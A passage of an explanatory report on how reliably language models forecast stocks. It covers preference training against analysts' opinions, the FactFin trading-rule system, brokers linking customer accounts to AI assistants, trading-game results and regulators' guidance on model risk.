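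Taking the median also has drawbacks. Suppose five articles about Calder lead to forecasts of 0.55, 0.50, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10, and the last comes from a report of accounting fraud. The median is 0.55, the same as it would be without the fraud report. The method also fails when facts matter only in combination. One article may report that a large loan falls due in March and another that Calder's bank has withdrawn its credit line. Neither looks alarming alone, but together they suggest that the company may run out of money.

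Reprints also remain a problem, because four copies of one story among seven articles can determine the median forecast. The user should merge duplicates before taking the median, and read any article whose forecast is far from the others.

### Training a model to resist opinions

Editing the input does nothing for someone who wants the model to handle ordinary, opinionated reports. Hu and Zhao therefore retrained three small open models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. They built each training example in four steps:

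1. Take an analyst's report with its rating and opinions intact. This is the input.
2. Have a language model answer by following the analyst's logic. This is the rejected answer.
3. Give a language model the report without the opinions, tell it how the stock went on to perform, and ask for reasoning that leads to that result. This is the preferred answer.
4. Train the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely.

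The training tries to increase the quantity

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{preferred})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{preferred})} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{rejected})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{rejected})},$$

where $P_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the model gave an answer before training and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the probability it gives now. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the quantity rises from 0 to $\ln 2 + \ln 2 \approx 1.39$. Comparing each answer with its old probability keeps the model from scoring well merely because it already favoured the preferred answer.

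After training, Qwen3-8B's forecasts matched the stocks' later performance 38.2% of the time, up from 33.1% when it read the full reports before training. All three models also scored 1.3 to 2.2 points higher than they had with the opinionated sentences removed.

The weakness is in step 3. If Calder's shares fell after the report, the preferred answer would be that weak orders outweighed rising revenue, but if they rose, it would be, with equal confidence, that revenue mattered more. Often a reader could not have predicted from the report which would happen, so the model may learn to write persuasive explanations, in hindsight, for outcomes that were largely luck.

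The training could also have taught the model which answers are common. If the training reports resembled the whole collection, about 40% of the preferred answers would have been "neutral", while analysts rate only about a quarter of companies that way. By the formula above, a model with no skill would score 38.2% if it answered "neutral" 82% of the time. Hu and Zhao conclude that the training reduced herding, but they report the model's accuracy after training, not how often it follows a false rating.

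A cleaner design would reward the model for ignoring a false rating, whatever the shares did next. The preferred answer could be the one the model gives to a version of the report without opinions, and the rejected answer could be the one it switches to because of the false rating. The test reports should also come from later dates than the training reports, so that the model can't score well by using what it learned about a particular stock or month.

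### Having the model write trading rules

Li and colleagues found that trading systems often kept the same decision when the data changed, so they developed FactFin. In FactFin, the language model writes a computer program, and the program rather than the model decides whether to buy a stock, using prices, financial indicators and news.

The system first converts the news into numbers for tone and topic. The model then writes a rule, and a search procedure repeatedly modifies it and keeps the versions that perform well. Finally, a simulator alters the market data and favours rules whose decisions and confidence change in response.

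Li and colleagues tested FactFin with GPT-4o from July 2024 to June 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The table compares FactFin's total return with the return from holding each asset and with that of the best of nine other systems.

| Asset | Buy and hold | Best other system | FactFin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −3.4% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| Nvidia | 27.8% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
| Tesla | 57.9% | 115.1% | 165.0% |
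| BYD | 32.4% | 58.0% | 84.2% |
| Tencent | 36.8% | 66.3% | 81.4% |
| Bitcoin | 70.4% | 134.4% | 171.5% |

On average, FactFin's return was 32% higher in relative terms than that of the best other system, and its Sharpe ratio was 23% higher. The simulator seems to have contributed. Without it, the return was 28.1% on Apple and 130.9% on Tesla.

A written rule is useful because a person can read it and it always makes the same decision given the same numbers. But these returns cover one year and six famous assets, five of which rose. A search that tries many rules will also find some that fit past prices by luck, so the result can be trusted only if the test year was kept entirely out of the search.

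FactFin's response to altered data is hard to interpret. Its decisions stayed the same in only 24% to 34% of altered cases, depending on the asset, compared with 64% to 68% for the competitor that changed its decisions most on each asset. However, a system choosing at random among buy, sell and hold would repeat its decision 33% of the time. The simulator rewards change without checking that the decision moves in a sensible direction, so it can favour rules that react to noise. The tester should add cases with a known right answer, such as a cut in debt, which should never turn a "buy" into a "sell".

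Opinion can also affect the rule through the tone scores. If the software rates "a pause before an exciting recovery" as positive, the higher score may lead the rule to buy Calder. Running the rule on the cheerful and gloomy versions of the note would show whether the tone changes its decision.

### Customers who trade through Claude and ChatGPT

These remedies matter more now that people can connect language models to their brokerage accounts. On 25 August 2026, the German company Scalable Capital (2026) began letting customers connect their accounts to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which can analyse their holdings, set up a savings plan or prepare a trade. The company has more than a million customers, who hold over €60 billion on its platform.

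The customer must approve each trade and savings plan, and the assistant can't withdraw money. Scalable Capital also lets customers restrict an assistant to reading the account. The company says that the assistants' recommendations are not its investment advice and that customers trade at their own risk. It doesn't yet know whether the service improves returns, according to The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants*.

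Other brokers set different limits on what AI can do. According to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*, IG Australia lets ChatGPT read an account but not trade, Interactive Brokers lets an AI assistant draft orders for the customer to approve, and Robinhood offers separate accounts in which AI agents trade independently.

Approval protects customers from trades they didn't intend, but it doesn't stop them from counting the same opinion twice. A customer who has read the Calder analyst's note may approve Claude's suggestion to buy because it seems to confirm the note.

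### The test in which Claude beat people 76% of the time

*A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) covers the launch and a trading game in which Claude beat human players in 76% of about 200 sessions. ChatGPT won 63%, Grok 51% and Gemini 43%. Hong also reports the main caveat, that the models took far too much risk.

The game comes from *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) by Elm Wealth, the wealth management firm that had earlier shown people the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page. In the new version, people and models read the same 15 front pages, one from each year between 2008 and 2022, and bet on American stocks and government bonds. Everyone started with $1 million in play money, and whoever finished with more won.

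Claude's average bet on stocks was 10.8 times its wealth, so a 9.3% move in the wrong direction would wipe out all of that wealth. American stocks have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. Elm Wealth had told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor, for whom such bets make no sense.

Three other features of the game make the 76% less impressive:

- **The opponents were weak.** They were visitors to a website playing with pretend money, and about 20% of them went bust. When Elm Wealth had five professional traders play the earlier version, they predicted the market's direction about as well as Claude and ChatGPT did, and most of them chose sensible bet sizes.
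- **There were few separate outcomes.** Claude predicted the direction correctly 60.7% of the time over ten rounds, but every round used the same 15 days. With one bet on stocks and one on bonds each day, that is about 18 out of 30. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 18% of the time.
- **The models may have remembered the days.** Every date fell well before the models' release. Elm Wealth told them to use only general knowledge and monitored the written reasoning of all but Grok. Neither precaution rules out memory, as the recall experiments showed.

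The game also gave players the next day's news, so it tests whether a model understands how markets react to an event. That skill is useful for explaining the news. Real investors don't have the news in advance, so the game is poor evidence that Claude would make money for a Scalable customer.

Elm Wealth also reduced the excessive bets by running more capable versions of the models and telling them to read the firm's book on how much to invest. Claude's average stock bet fell from 5.2 to 1.7 times its wealth, while its accuracy hardly changed. A user can get the same protection more reliably by setting a maximum trade size outside the model.

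Models have done worse in short contests that required real forecasts. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports on Alpha Arena, in which eight leading models traded American technology stocks in four two-week contests, each with $10,000 per contest. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall. In one contest, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, results from six weeks of live trading ranged from a gain of nearly 10% to a loss of 15.1%. These periods are much too short to rank the models, but the results show how much a user's return can depend on which model they choose.

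### What regulators and professional bodies expect

Securities regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI tools. In March 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority warned individual investors that publicly available AI tools can give wrong or outdated answers and that financial regulators don't supervise them. The American broker regulator FINRA applies the same rules whether a person or a program produces a recommendation. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, describes good practice for generative AI, including testing for accuracy, keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording the model version and having people review the results. In June 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposed rule that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that guides investors.

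The CFA Institute gives the most specific advice on opinion and framing. It recommends that investment firms vary the wording, order and context of their prompts, measure how much the answers change and decide in advance how much change is acceptable. It also advises firms to hide company names and dates where appropriate, compare models from different providers and repeat the tests when a model changes. For important decisions, it says a named person should approve the output and the firm should keep enough evidence for a later audit. This is professional guidance and is not legally binding.

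Bank rules on model risk are looser than their reputation suggests. In April 2026, American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies. It describes sound practice for large banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets:

- State what a model is for before building it.
- Check that it works before first use, and compare its output with real outcomes afterwards.
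- Have independent experts challenge it.
- Analyse the risks again before using it for a new purpose.
- Apply the same principles to models bought from outside suppliers.

The guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so a bank that uses Claude to rate stocks has no specific model-risk rule to follow.

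It still has general duties. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI remains subject to the ordinary expectations for risk management and governance, and that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use it.

Examiners now have more detailed material for reviewing banks' AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has written a framework that includes AI used in market activities. It covers permitted uses, testing, human control, documentation and outside suppliers, and sorts systems into illustrative risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers.

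### A proposal for matching tests to uses

The idea of a permitted use suits stock forecasts because the same model can be safe for one job and unsafe for another. The table below is a proposal that no regulator has adopted as a standard. Each use also requires the results listed for the uses above it.

The numerical limits are judgments. A limit of 5 extra flips in 100 allows for some measurement error but excludes most of the herding described earlier. In the Calder example, the rating accounted for about 14 flips in 100, which is over that limit. That model could be used to generate questions about Calder, but its forecast shouldn't count as a separate input.

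The results apply only to the model version, prompt and type of document that the tester used. The tests have to be repeated for a new version, and also when an old version is used on different companies, such as small pump makers instead of American technology companies. If a user applies a remedy, such as merging duplicate stories, the tests should include it.

| Permitted use | Results needed first | Reason |
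|---|---|---|
| Summarising a document | In a sample of summaries, the figures match the source, no important fact is missing, and each opinion carries the name of the person who holds it | The reader can check a summary against the document. A model that would copy a "buy" rating can still report accurately that the analyst gave one. |
| Raising questions for an analyst | The model answers comprehension questions correctly, and its questions change when the facts change | A bad question wastes a few minutes, and the analyst finds the answer elsewhere. A model that ignores the facts would ask the same questions about every company. |
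| One input among several | On past dates, the recall question gives no sign that the model knows the outcome. Reversing the rating causes at most 5 more flips in 100 than the placebo, and extra copies of an article cause no more change than the placebo. Large changes in the evidence move the forecast in the right direction. The user averages about ten runs. | The other inputs often include the same analyst's report. If the model copies it, the user counts one opinion twice. |
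| Sole basis for a trade | Forecasts saved before the outcome beat always buying and a simple statistical model, after costs and adjustment for market exposure. The record has enough independent forecasts to detect the claimed edge, about 780 for a hit rate of 55%. A rule outside the model limits the size of each trade. | No other source can correct a mistake, and a model can pass every test of independence without knowing more than the price already reflects. Even Chen and Pu's live record doesn't yet meet all these conditions. |
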